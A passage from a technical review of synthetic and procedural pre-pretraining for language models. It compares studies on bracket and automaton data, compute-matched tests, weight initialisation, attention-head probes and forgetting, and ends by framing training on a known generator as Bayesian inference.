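### Models with up to 7 billion weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the recipe of 500 synthetic steps and 10,000 text steps but used about 32 times as many tokens per step. The first phase therefore had about 1 billion tokens and the natural-language phase 21 billion. They trained models with 500 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights on four kinds of text:

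- C4, which is all web text.
- Marin, a mixture with 93% web text and small amounts of code and mathematics.
- SmolLM3, a mixture with 80% web text and 15% code and mathematics.
- OLMo3, a mixture with 77% web text, together with code, mathematics and text extracted from academic PDFs.

The evaluation used ten English benchmarks, including science questions, reading comprehension and LAMBADA, where a model must supply the last word of a passage. Each reported gain is an average over six checkpoints from the second half of training. The overall score averages four categories, and LAMBADA is the only benchmark in its category, so it counts for a quarter of the overall score.

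Training first on k-Shuffle Dyck brackets raised the overall score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and text. The average gain was 0.8 points at 500 million weights, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. The control, which had 500 extra steps of natural-language text instead, changed the score by −0.2, +0.4 and +0.2 at those sizes, so most of the gain came from the brackets rather than the extra training.

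Most of these results come from single runs. For the 3-billion-weight model on Marin, however, Yamaguchi and colleagues trained three pairs of models with different seeds, and the gains were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. These gains varied far less than the token savings in Riazhskykh and colleagues' smaller models. Larger batches probably helped, since they average out more of the noise in each update.

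The exception was OLMo3, where brackets lowered the score by 0.5 points at 1 billion weights and left it unchanged at 3 billion. One possible reason is that models already learn from code and mathematics whatever they would learn from brackets. To test this, Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics in Marin from 1.3% to 17%, which also reduced its web text to the same share as in OLMo3. Brackets then raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 1.9 for the original mixture, so neither code and mathematics nor the smaller share of web text explains the OLMo3 result.

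Removing all web text from Marin and keeping only code and mathematics reduced the gain to 0.2 points. The paper concludes that pre-pretraining is useful only if the second phase includes web text. The small gain may be partly due to the benchmarks, which consist of English prose. A model trained mostly on code has little chance to show an improvement on them.

### The saving of 21 billion tokens

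Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained some models for longer to test whether the early advantage shrinks. The table shows the overall scores of models trained with and without a first phase on k-Shuffle Dyck.

| Text tokens | C4, 3B: without | with | Marin, 3B: without | with | Marin, 7B: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 billion | 49.7 | 51.0 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.6 |
| 42 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 59.7 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
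| 63 billion | 54.4 | 55.2 | 60.8 | 62.3 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 75.5 billion | – | – | – | – | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| 84 billion | 55.9 | 56.8 | 62.0 | 63.3 | – | – |
| 100 billion | 57.5 | 59.1 | 64.7 | 65.9 | – | – |

The model trained on brackets scored higher at all 14 points. On Marin, the 3-billion-weight model reached 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the baseline had reached only 62.0 after 84 billion. The reported saving of at least 21 billion tokens comes from this comparison, and achieving it took about 1 billion synthetic tokens.

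The saving in tokens appears in fewer settings than the gain in scores. On Marin, it also appears one row earlier, where the model trained on brackets scored 61.3 after 42 billion tokens and the baseline scored 60.8 after 63 billion. It never appears on C4, where the model trained on brackets scored 55.2 after 63 billion tokens and the baseline scored 55.9 after 84 billion, or in the 7-billion-parameter model. Each curve comes from one run.

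The average gain on Marin was 1.3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter one. The benefit may shrink as models grow, but the larger model was also trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, compared with 33 for the smaller one, and used a lower learning rate. The larger model's gain was highest at the end of training, when it reached 1.0 points.

### Retrieval or grammar

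Hu and colleagues attributed the benefit of brackets to a bias towards grammatical structure, partly because BLiMP scores rose. If that is right, gains on the benchmarks should come with gains on BLiMP. Yamaguchi and colleagues checked this in their 12 combinations of size and text. They call an improvement stable if its average over the six checkpoints is larger than its standard deviation.

| Measure | Improved | Stable improvement |
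|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Verbatim retrieval | 12 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| BLiMP | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

They conclude that brackets teach a model to retrieve information from far back in its input rather than teaching it grammar. Two other results support this. The benchmarks that improved most consistently were HellaSwag, ReCoRD and LAMBADA, which all require information from an earlier part of the passage. In the 3-billion-weight models, NCA data raised the benchmark average by 1.2 points, nearly as much as the 1.3 from k-Shuffle Dyck, although an automaton has no nesting or anything resembling a sentence.

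The count of one in 12 is weaker evidence against an improvement in grammar than it seems, because BLiMP scores fluctuate so much during training that a real gain of one point would rarely count as stable. In six of the 12 combinations, the change at the last checkpoint had the opposite sign to the average change. On C4, after 100 billion tokens, the 3-billion-weight model trained on brackets scored 64.4% on BLiMP and its baseline scored 79.9%, even though the bracket model was ahead on the benchmarks.

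Averaged over all 12 combinations, k-Shuffle Dyck raised BLiMP scores by about 0.7 points, close to what Hu and colleagues had reported. Almost half of that average comes from the one stable gain, on OLMo3 at 1 billion weights, where the baseline scored unusually low. k-Shuffle Dyck raised the score there by 4.1 points, but the natural-language control raised it by 3.7, so little of the gain can be attributed to the brackets. The data are compatible with a small effect on grammar or with none.

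The evidence that better retrieval explains the benchmark gains is also mixed. In the three pairs of runs on Marin, the retrieval loss changed by −0.073, +0.014 and −0.040. Retrieval got slightly worse in the second pair, yet the benchmark gain was 1.9 points, as large as in the first. On OLMo3, retrieval improved without a benchmark gain. In the 3-billion-weight model, both brackets and automata improved retrieval while the benchmark average stayed the same, and the natural-language control improved retrieval most. Because the retrieval score covers the whole passage, it may also partly reflect better language modelling in general.

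Yamaguchi and colleagues' suggestion that k-Shuffle Dyck trains retrieval of a specific earlier token is also doubtful, because a model only has to track which bracket types are open. In Jiang and colleagues' two-layer tests, nested brackets greatly improved recall, but crossing brackets did not. k-Shuffle Dyck may instead teach models to use distant context more generally, which would fit the benchmark results equally well.

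### Why Set helped small models and harmed large ones

The Set task, in which a model copies a list without its repeats, was one of the best pretraining sources in the smaller models of Wu, Li and Liang and of Jiang and colleagues, but it sharply lowered scores in the 3-billion-parameter models of Yamaguchi and colleagues. The benchmark average fell by 7.2 points and the LAMBADA score by 11.2, and the average fell on all four kinds of text.

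Yamaguchi and colleagues explain this by retrieval. In their view, a model can solve Set by tracking which tokens it has already seen, without finding any specific earlier position. But the model must also write the remaining tokens in their original order. To continue `3 1 3 2 → 3 1`, it has to find its place in the input and move to the next number it hasn't yet written. This requires at least as much lookup as crossing brackets do.

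The two versions of the task also differ in ways that have nothing to do with retrieval:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | up to 128 tokens | 2,048 numbers |
| Tokens that count towards the loss | only the answer | the whole sequence |
| Synthetic tokens | about 2 million | about 1 billion |
| Embeddings after the first phase | new | kept |

The loss may be the most important difference. If the program draws its numbers uniformly from the 999 possible values, a sequence of 2,048 numbers has about 1,300 random numbers followed by about 730 that the model can work out. Almost two thirds of the training signal then comes from noise. In experiments by Hu and by Ri and Tsuruoka, training on random data had already made models worse. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by not training on the input.

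The amount of synthetic data is a less likely cause. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on even more data from Set, Sort and Union, in short sequences, its final perplexity was still slightly lower than the baseline's.

The harm also varied widely. On SmolLM3, the score fell by 8.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 between checkpoints of the same run. A model that had simply learned something useless would more likely trail by a steady margin. These runs may have become unstable during the natural-language phase, and with one run for each kind of text, it is hard to tell whether the same thing would happen with another seed. The result shows that a badly chosen first phase can do damage that 21 billion tokens of text don't repair, but it is weak evidence about the Set task in the form that worked before.

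### Three tests at equal compute

The experiments above were additive comparisons. In their compute-matched tests, Stern and colleagues used k-Shuffle Dyck, NCA data, computer code and data from DeclRef, their own generator, which is meant to train models to look up definitions. Each DeclRef sequence declares invented names with values, as in `declare r Q S T`, and later refers back to them, so that `reference r` should usually be followed by `Q S T`. Names can also go out of scope, like variables inside a function.

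They tuned each method's settings with up to 30 trial runs in most experiments and trained every final model with three seeds. In one set of experiments, they tried a different optimiser for the synthetic phase on the advice of Lee and Han, who developed the NCA method, and the change improved the synthetic methods' results. The synthetic phase did not improve loss in any compute-matched test.

The first test limited text to 100 million tokens and computation to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Devoting 1, 5 or 10% of the computation to any of the three kinds of procedural data led to a higher loss than using it for more passes over the same text.

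In this test, the compute budget allowed the baseline, which has about 561 million weights, only about three passes over its text, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token. Stern and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muennighoff and others, which found that up to four passes are almost as good as new text. The test therefore compared procedural data with something close to fresh text. Procedural data might do better when the alternative is repeating the same text dozens of times.

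In the second test, text was plentiful and the best model size was found separately for each method and budget. The table shows the loss on web text in bits per byte.

| First phase | 10¹⁸ operations | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9794 | 0.9234 | 0.8733 |
| C4, 5% | 0.9804 | 0.9238 | 0.8735 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 1% | 0.9802 | 0.9248 | 0.8765 |
| k-Shuffle Dyck, 5% | 0.9828 | 0.9270 | 0.8763 |
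| NCA, 1% | 0.9803 | 0.9239 | 0.8751 |
| NCA, 5% | 0.9830 | 0.9272 | 0.8765 |
| DeclRef, 5% | 0.9827 | 0.9265 | 0.8758 |

The differences are small, but they can be compared with the effect of using less compute. Tripling the compute lowers the baseline's loss by 5 to 6%. On that curve, discarding 5% of the smallest budget would raise the loss from 0.9794 to about 0.982. The models that used this 5% to train on brackets or automata ended at about 0.983, roughly the same loss as if that compute had gone unused.

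Stern and colleagues also fitted a curve to each method's results across the three budgets to see whether any would overtake the baseline with more computation. None improved significantly faster than the baseline, but three budgets are too few to extrapolate far beyond the tested range.

The third test was a long training run of a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, about 57 per weight. Replacing 1% of the tokens with brackets or automata did not improve the loss. It also barely changed the score on DCLM CORE, a suite of 22 benchmarks rescaled so that guessing gives roughly 0. The baseline scored 26.3%, compared with 26.4% with automata and 26.2% with brackets.

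There were a few exceptions on other tests. Replacing 10% of the budget with DeclRef in the scarce-text setting raised BLiMP from 72.1% to 73.1%, even though the loss was worse. At the smallest budget with plentiful text, DeclRef and code raised the DCLM CORE score from 8.8% to 10–11%. A first phase on C4 also raised it to 10.6%, so the improvement doesn't depend on synthetic data.

### Where extra synthetic data still helped

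Stern and colleagues did find a benefit when the synthetic phase was added without reducing the amount of text. In this additive comparison, they trained models with 336 million weights on 50 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens of text. Training first on brackets or automata lowered the loss at 50 and 100 million tokens, even against the best-initialised baseline. A person hears and reads a comparable amount of language while growing up, so the finding supports the original scientific idea that abstract structure can make up for limited language experience.

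For 50 million tokens of text, the best amount of NCA data was 500 million tokens, ten times as much. The scarce-text test suggests that someone with enough spare computation to train on that much NCA data should use it to repeat the text instead.

With 1 billion tokens of text, the gain disappeared under the best initialisation. The best bracket phase in the search had only 5 million tokens, or about 20 updates, and a peak learning rate of 6 millionths. The best learning rate for automata was the same, less than a five-hundredth of the rate that worked best with 50 million tokens of text. A phase like this hardly changes the weights, so the best settings amounted to almost skipping the synthetic data.

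However, the benefit was still there at 1 billion tokens under the two other initialisations that Stern and colleagues tried, so whether pre-pretraining appeared to work depended on how the random weights were drawn.

### The dispute over initial weights

Stern and colleagues replicated Lee and colleagues' NCA experiment on a model with 400 million weights, using the released code and the same amounts of data. The NCA phase lowered the model's perplexity by 5.4%, compared with 8.6% in the original. They had to guess some details of the model and the data split, which may explain the difference.

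They then changed one thing. The original code drew the numbers in the embedding table from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, while most other weights had a standard deviation of 0.02. Stern and colleagues used 0.02 for the embeddings as well. If the perplexity of the original baseline is set to 100, the results are:

| Embedding scale | Baseline | With NCA phase |
|---|---|---|
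| 1 | 100 | 94.6 |
| 0.02 | 91.0 | about the same |

Rescaling the embeddings helped the baseline more than the automata had, at no cost, and removed the advantage of the NCA model.

A plausible explanation is that large embeddings initially outweigh the outputs of the network's layers. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running sum that starts with the token's embedding. If the embedding is large and the layers' outputs are small, the layers have little influence until training enlarges their outputs. An NCA phase could partly enlarge them in advance, and smaller embeddings would make this unnecessary. Stern and colleagues did not test this mechanism. It would resemble the 2022 finding by Wu, Li and Liang that random weights of a suitable size gave more than half of the benefit of training on Set.

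No single initialisation was best in every experiment. In the compute-matched tests, a "spectral" scheme, which scales the random weights to each layer's dimensions and starts some of them at zero, worked best at 1 billion tokens. In the replication of the NCA experiment, it also improved the baseline and narrowed the gap, but it was not the best of the three schemes that Stern and colleagues tried. A fair test therefore has to tune the initialisation for each architecture, but earlier studies had kept it fixed. Lee and colleagues had carefully tuned their baseline's learning rate and weight decay, but this could not reveal a problem with the embeddings.

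Two earlier controls seem to suggest the opposite. Accuracy dropped sharply when Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer, and it fell quickly when they added random noise. The sizes of the weights therefore can't explain those gains. But the models had two layers and were tested on tasks like recall and addition. These results show that procedural data leaves useful structure in a network, but not that this structure explains the lower loss on text in a larger model.

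As a control, Lee and colleagues used mimetic initialisation, which starts a model from random weights that imitate simple statistics of trained ones. The NCA model did better, and they conclude that its benefit goes beyond initialisation. This control is more directly relevant to text, but it leaves their conclusion uncertain. Their procedure draws new embeddings after the NCA phase, so imitating the statistics of the trained layers is not the same as rescaling the embeddings. An embedding table that is fifty times too large can still harm a baseline with mimetic weights.

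Both sides may be right. Models can learn real mechanisms from automata and brackets, but these mechanisms can still add very little if a well-initialised model learns them quickly from text. The gains at 50 and 100 million tokens fit this view, since a model with so little text has less opportunity to learn the mechanisms from it. Stern and colleagues also found that models lose their ability to predict the synthetic data soon after switching to text.

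The dispute does not yet cover the largest NCA result, which came from the model with 3 billion weights. Lee and colleagues do not discuss the rescaled baseline, and Stern and colleagues tested it only on the 400-million-weight model.

### How far the results can be reconciled

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Weights | Main measure | Initialisation varied | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
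| Riazhskykh and colleagues | 0.25 to 0.9 billion | tokens saved | no | 3 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.4 to 3 billion | perplexity | only as a control | 4 in the main runs |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 0.5 to 7 billion | benchmarks | no | mostly 1 |
| Stern and colleagues | up to 0.9 billion | bits per byte | yes | 3 |

The results differ partly because the studies used different amounts of text. The experiments in which pretraining on brackets reduced the tokens needed by a fifth or a third all stopped early, when an initial advantage matters most. Stern and colleagues also found gains when text was scarce, so both sets of results indicate that extra procedural data can help a model trained on very little text.

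The extra compute from the synthetic phase is unlikely to explain much of the gain that Yamaguchi and colleagues report. In their long runs, this phase made up about 1% of training, and cutting the text budget by that amount would hardly have changed the scores. In their shorter runs, an equally long first phase on ordinary text brought little improvement.

The choice of measure could matter more. Yamaguchi and colleagues claim no improvement in validation loss, the measure on which Stern and colleagues base their main conclusion. A model can get better at using distant context without a visible change in its average loss, because most words in a text are predictable from the few before them. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, since six of the ten benchmarks that Yamaguchi and colleagues used are also in DCLM CORE. Their 1-billion-weight models gained 1.4 points on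 average, while the 881-million-weight model of Stern and colleagues gained nothing. The DCLM CORE scores varied by almost a point between seeds, which could hide a small gain but probably not a 1.4-point gain in both the bracket and the NCA models.

The remaining differences are in how the models were set up. Yamaguchi and colleagues carried the embeddings over from the first phase, while Stern and colleagues replaced them, which may have discarded something useful. Stern and colleagues also used a newer optimiser, Muon, for most of the weights, and tuned their baseline more thoroughly. The problem with large embeddings probably doesn't affect Yamaguchi and colleagues' models, because they use the same table for embeddings and output, and such tables normally start with small values. A different initialisation might still have improved their baseline, as the spectral scheme did in the compute-matched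 study.

Other generators may also work better than the bracket and NCA programs, which Stern and colleagues used with their published settings. In *PRECOCIAL*, data-generating programs found by automatic search gave lower perplexity on text and code than the published generators of Jiang and colleagues, by 0.37 on average. The models had only 0.69 million weights and trained six times as long on synthetic data as on text, so the result may not carry over to normal training.

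The most useful next experiment would be to repeat the 3-billion-weight runs of Lee and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues with several seeds and an initialisation tuned for the baseline, measuring both loss and benchmark performance. Until then, the benchmark gains at 3 billion weights are the best evidence that procedural pretraining helps models of a practical size. The gains in perplexity might not reappear in that experiment, and the best reason to doubt them is the rescaled NCA baseline.

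## What the network keeps from the synthetic phase

Loss and benchmark scores can't show whether a synthetic phase teaches the network something specific or only gives it better starting weights. Several groups have therefore examined the models themselves by switching off attention heads, resetting chosen layers, recording where the models attend, and testing whether a model can still predict synthetic data after training on text. Most found that a synthetic phase changes the network in ways that outlast it. It is harder to show that these changes preserve what the synthetic data taught, or that they cause the gains on text.

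### Attention heads that serve both brackets and English

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model uses the same attention heads for English as for brackets. Their smaller model, Pythia 160M, has 144 heads. The test had four steps:

1. They trained the model on k-Shuffle Dyck.
2. They ran a pruning algorithm that switches off heads while keeping the loss on brackets as low as possible, and stopped when half the heads were off. A switched-off head always outputs its average value, so it no longer carries information about the particular sequence.
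3. They switched all the heads back on and trained the whole model on C4.
4. They switched off the same half again and measured the loss on English and the BLiMP score.

The heads the algorithm kept for brackets worked better on English than randomly chosen sets of the same size, and better than the half it discarded (p ≪ 0.001). The bracket heads alone did not match the full model, so English also depends on heads outside this group.

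Reducing the model to its bracket heads lowered accuracy much more on morphology (the forms of words, 27% of BLiMP) than on syntax and semantics (the rest). This fits the idea that brackets train heads to track sentence structure. But in the full model, training on brackets first had also improved accuracy on morphology, which Hu and colleagues call a second-order effect. This may be because some heads already track structure, so others can learn word forms sooner.

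Random sets of heads are a fairly weak comparison. Some heads, such as those in certain layers, may matter for almost any data, and a search on brackets would find them too. A stronger control would switch off the same heads in a model trained only on English, or repeat the search after a first phase on English. The result also doesn't show what the heads do in the finished model, where a head that once attended to open brackets may have a different function.

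### Resetting layers between the phases

Jiang et al. and Lee et al. located the benefit of the synthetic phase by resetting some of the trained weights to new random values before the next phase. If resetting the attention layers removes the benefit, those layers carried it.

Jiang and colleagues first did this with their two-layer models. The table shows accuracy on four of their tests.

| Weights kept from the first phase | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
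|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 59% | 76% | 83% |
| Set: all | 19% | 53% | 45% | 94% |
| Set: attention only | 89% | 81% | 54% | 98% |
| Rule 110: all | 11% | 70% | 91% | 77% |
| Rule 110: MLP only | 9% | 63% | 71% | 77% |
| Attention from Set, MLP from Rule 110 | 94% | 80% | 83% | 99% |

Pretraining on Set had almost no apparent benefit for recall when the whole network was transferred, but resetting the MLP layers raised the score from 19% to 89%. The attention layers had evidently learned to find a matching item, but the MLP layers had adapted to Set's own output and interfered with recall. A test that transfers the whole network can therefore miss a useful skill.

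For the last row, Jiang and colleagues combined layers from two separately trained models. The combination had the best average over the four tests, 89%, compared with 81% for Set's attention layers alone. On reversed addition, it beat the baseline by seven points, which neither part did alone, but that gain is small next to the baseline's standard deviation of 23 points between seeds.

The trained heads also had sharp attention, concentrating on a few positions. Transferring only the sharpest heads worked as well as transferring all of them, and sometimes better. To test whether sharpness alone was enough, Jiang and colleagues trained models with an extra loss term that rewards it. This did not reproduce the benefit, so it matters which positions the heads attend to.

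On text and code, the most useful layers depended on the data:

| Later training data | Jiang and colleagues: best weights to keep | Lee and colleagues: effect of resets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | MLP only | Resetting attention hurts most; resetting MLP layers helps |
| Code without comments | Attention only | – |
| Code with comments | All | Resetting attention hurts most; resetting MLP layers matters little |
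| Mathematics questions | All | – |

The two studies disagree most clearly about natural language. On C4, Jiang and colleagues' model matched the baseline with 55% of the text when it kept all its weights, and with 42% when it kept just the MLP layers. Lee and colleagues found that keeping the MLP layers made results on web text worse.

The synthetic data may explain this. A model can store much of a fixed rule such as Sort in its MLP weights, but it needs attention to infer each automaton's new rule from earlier tokens. Lee and colleagues' synthetic phase also had almost 80 times as many tokens and a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols. That gave the MLP layers more opportunity to learn patterns that occur only in automata.

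The initialisation experiments raise another possibility, that Jiang and colleagues' MLP layers helped because their weights had a better size. This would explain how the layers could help even though lists of numbers contain none of the facts that MLP layers are thought to store, a puzzle that Jiang and colleagues point out. Their test with shuffled weights doesn't settle the matter, because it covered only the two-layer models. Training the same model on each kind of synthetic data and resetting the same layers would settle the disagreement directly.

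Lee and colleagues ran a control on web text with 400-million-weight models, in which they drew random weights that matched simple statistics of the automaton-trained ones. The control model's perplexity was 17.77, compared with 17.83 for the baseline and 16.32 for the automaton-trained model, so the copied statistics gave only about 4% of the benefit. The arrangement of the weights seems to matter, although the control doesn't rule out that larger embeddings held the baseline back.

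### Induction heads

Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, a mechanism that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a text contains the list "window, door, roof" and later repeats "window", an induction head attends from the second "window" to the word that followed the first, "door", and makes "door" more likely as the next word. Tests of verbatim retrieval measure this skill. Olsson and others have identified induction heads as an important basis for in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights.

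The probe used four models with 1.6 billion weights that had trained on automata but not yet on text. Lee and colleagues gave each model a random sequence of between 16 and 96 tokens, followed by the same sequence again. They measured how strongly each head attended from each token in the second half to the token that had followed its first occurrence. In a control, the second half was a different random sequence. Subtracting the control score excludes heads that always attend a fixed distance back, whatever the tokens are.

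A head counted as prefix-matching if it scored higher than 99% of the heads in four untrained models, so 1% of untrained heads qualify, or about 8 of the 768 in each model. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many, roughly 170 heads, or 22%.

The increase is large, but the threshold is low. Untrained heads spread their attention almost evenly, so a head could pass by giving only slightly more attention to the right token. The probe also tests only whether a head attends to the right token, not whether the model then copies it.

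Lee and colleagues take the result as evidence that training on automata leaves a real mechanism in the weights. The result supports that conclusion for the start of the text phase. But ordinary text also leads models to form induction heads, and the study compares the automaton-trained models only with untrained ones. A model trained only on text may therefore soon learn the same mechanism.

### Differences that develop during the text phase

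Some effects of the synthetic phase last through the text phase, or become visible only then. Lee and colleagues measured how far back each layer attended, on average, after training on text. In the baseline, early layers attended to distant tokens and later layers to nearby ones. In the model that had started with automata, the pattern was reversed. The synthetic phase evidently changed the division of labour between layers, though this doesn't show that the new division is better.

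Guo and colleagues followed such a change over time. They trained models on sequences from random networks and then on C4 with some random noise. They then replaced some tokens in clean text with random ones and measured how much of each corrupted token's attention went to other corrupted tokens. They call this noise self-modelling, because the model uses noise to predict more noise.

At the start of text training, this share was higher than in the baseline, whereas it should have been low if the synthetic phase had taught the model to ignore noise. It fell below the baseline within the first 2,000 text steps and stayed there, while in the baseline it rose as training went on. The largest differences were in layers 8 to 11, near the end of the network, and they grew with the amount of noise in the training data. Guo and colleagues conclude that the synthetic phase changes how the model later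 learns rather than giving it a ready-made filter.

A head start would not explain the reduced attention to noise well, because the baseline's attention to noise increased with training. A model that was merely further along should have shown more of it. It is less certain that the reduced attention caused the lower loss. Noise filled entire sequences in the training data, so attending to earlier noise could help a model recognise that more would follow. Guo and colleagues also did not switch off the heads in question to see whether the advantage disappeared.

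Cheng and colleagues looked for lasting changes over a much longer run, with about 109 billion tokens of text. They gave their models 15,000 held-out text samples and recorded the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer produces for a token. A measure called RankMe estimates how many independent directions these states use. It would be 100 if the states varied equally in 100 directions and no others, and much lower if a few of those directions accounted for most of the variation.

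RankMe rose and then fell during the text phase in every model. It fell furthest in the model trained first on logical derivations, whose hidden states became concentrated in fewer directions than those of the baseline or the models trained on brackets and lists. The gap was largest late in training. As with attention to noise, the model did not simply preserve a property it had when text training began.

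Cheng and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which scores how far two layers agree on which inputs are similar. The logic model's layers formed clearer groups, with high similarity within each group and lower similarity between groups. Its middle layers also resembled the baseline's less than the other models' middle layers did.

These results come from one full run per condition. Shorter runs with three seeds, on 10 billion tokens, gave consistent similarity patterns, so the grouping of the layers is less likely to be due to chance. Logic may still not be the cause, because the conditions also differed in the length of their synthetic sequences.

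### Whether compact representations make a model easier to compress

Cheng and colleagues reasoned that a model with more compact representations should lose less accuracy when some of its weights are removed. They pruned weights with Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the typical strength of its input and sets the weights with the smallest products to zero. The table shows accuracy on the 17 elemental tasks. The accuracies for the pruned models are derived from the relative losses that Cheng and colleagues report.

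| First phase | All weights | 40% of weights removed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 58% | 24.7% |
| Set, Sort and Union | 77% | 53% | 31.6% |
| k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck | 80% | 63% | 22.0% |
| Logical derivations | 87% | 75% | 14.4% |

With about 33% of its weights removed, the logic model was as accurate as the unpruned baseline. The relative losses are better evidence that it tolerates pruning, because it started ten points ahead and could lose that lead without falling behind. Its perplexity on ordinary text also rose least, which matters because some of the 17 tasks have only a few questions.

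The link between compactness and pruning is weaker. Before the text phase, the attention weights of all three synthetically trained models were concentrated in fewer directions than the baseline's random weights. Yet pruning damaged the model trained on lists more than the baseline, so low rank at the start of text training doesn't guarantee tolerance to pruning. Lower rank in the finished model may still help, but four models are too few to establish this.

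### Forgetting the synthetic data

Stern and colleagues asked how long a model can still predict the synthetic data after it starts training on text. Researchers usually can't measure this, because they replace the embeddings and output head when the text phase begins. Stern and colleagues instead gave each model one vocabulary that covered both text and synthetic tokens. They spent 5% of the computation on crossing brackets, automata or computer code, and the rest on web text.

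The models learned each kind of data during the first phase, but their loss on it began to rise as soon as the text phase started. In a second set of runs, Stern and colleagues made the same data 5% of every batch. These models kept improving on it until the end of training.

Mixing did not clearly help with text. The mixed runs finished with a slightly lower loss on web text than the runs with a separate first phase, but the difference was not significant for every kind of data. The difference is also hard to interpret because Stern and colleagues did not tune these runs. For example, the two bracket models had different numbers of layers.

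The learning rates may also have made forgetting more likely. The peak was 0.00006 for automata and 0.00003 for brackets, compared with 0.03 in the text phase that followed. The synthetic phase therefore made small changes to the weights, which the text phase could easily overwrite. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same peak rate in both phases. But low rates can't be the whole explanation, because the code run followed a single schedule throughout and its loss on code also rose.

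### Can a mechanism outlast the skill that taught it?

Stern and colleagues infer from the model's forgetting of the synthetic data that the inductive bias from that phase may not survive either. They argue that if the model had kept a useful bias, it should have kept at least part of its ability on the data that created the bias.

Predicting brackets requires a general mechanism for looking back to find brackets that are still open, and specific knowledge of which tokens pair up, such as that token 209 closes token 81. Training on text does nothing to preserve these pairings, and losing them alone would ruin the model's bracket predictions. The model could still use the same attention heads to look back through English.

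Stern and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. A model may stop predicting synthetic tokens simply because they no longer occur, but that can't explain why the loss on code rose, since most code tokens also occur in web text. They take the rise as a sign that text training overwrites the bias itself.

The code result rules out the simplest version of the reply, in which only unused tokens suffer, but not the general version. Predicting code well also depends on its indentation, common commands and the names of standard functions. A model can get worse at predicting these and still be able to find where a variable received its value.

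An experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests that loss on synthetic data is a poor measure of what that data shares with text. They trained a model only on web text and tested it on automata, with each text token mapped to an automaton token. The model got slightly better at predicting automata early in training, so text seems to teach something useful for that task, but further training on text made its predictions worse. A model trained first on automata would probably also lose some of its skill at predicting them during text training, even if it kept what the two kinds of data have in common.

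Researchers have also found direct evidence that some effects last. The attention heads that Hu and colleagues selected using brackets still mattered after 10,000 training steps on English, and a synthetic phase changed how attention and representations developed in the models of Lee, Guo and Cheng and their colleagues. In Mita and colleagues' experiment, a preference for one reading direction lasted through 25,000 training steps on text. We therefore can't infer that a network has lost a bias just because it has lost a skill. But a difference that lasts may not keep helping the model, and these studies don't follow an identified mechanism through the text phase and show that the gain depends on it.

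The mixed runs also cast doubt on forgetting as the reason Stern and colleagues found no gain at equal compute, because those models did not forget and still showed no clear advantage on text. A simpler explanation is that this much web text teaches the useful mechanisms anyway. Stern and colleagues point out that a better mixing schedule might change this result.

To separate the skill from the mechanism, an experimenter could train the model on brackets again after the text phase and compare its learning speed with that of a model trained only on text. If the retrained model learned faster, something from the synthetic phase would have survived, even though the loss on brackets had risen. Freezing the network and refitting only the embeddings, as Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did in 2020, would show whether the surviving part is in the layers rather than the embeddings. Repeating the induction-head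 probe at intervals during the text phase would show whether the heads that formed on automata persist, and how soon the text-only model catches up.

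## Training on a known generator as Bayesian inference

Researchers usually learn how a generator affects a network by training the network and measuring the result, but they can work out part of the effect in advance if the generator draws a new hidden rule for every sequence. The network with the lowest possible loss on such data predicts by applying Bayes' rule to the sequence so far, using the generator's probability of drawing each rule as the prior. Those probabilities therefore determine how this ideal network generalises from a short sequence. Real networks only approximate the ideal, and the result does not apply to the training on text that follows pre-pretraining.

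### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose a generator first draws a rule r with probability w(r) and then writes a sequence x, which has probability p(x | r) under that rule. NCA data has this form, because Lee and colleagues draw a new random automaton for every sequence. The network sees the sequence but never the rule. Across all rules, a sequence x appears with probability

ξ(x) = Σ_r w(r) p(x | r).

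Let q(x) be the probability that the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. The expected loss is the average of −log q(x) over the generator's sequences, and it splits into two parts:

Σ_x ξ(x) log(1/q(x)) = Σ_x ξ(x) log(1/ξ(x)) + Σ_x ξ(x) log(ξ(x)/q(x)).

The first part is the entropy of the data, the randomness that no predictor can remove, and it is the same for every network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between ξ and q, which is zero if q equals ξ and positive otherwise. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing q closer to ξ, and no network can achieve a lower expected loss than ξ.

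To get next-token predictions from ξ, one divides the probability of the longer sequence by the probability of the shorter one. This gives

ξ(next | so far) = Σ_r w(r | so far) p(next | so far, r),

with w(r | so far) = w(r) p(so far | r) / ξ(so far).

The second line is Bayes' rule, where w(r) is the prior and w(r | so far) is the posterior. The best predictor averages the predictions of all the rules, giving more weight to rules that the generator uses often or that fit the sequence so far.

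*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to a 2019 paper by Ortega and others. The result assumes that the network can represent ξ and that the optimiser finds the right weights. In the special case where the program always follows the same rule, as k-Dyck does, the network has no rule to infer, and the best predictor reproduces the program's probabilities.

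### Two coins

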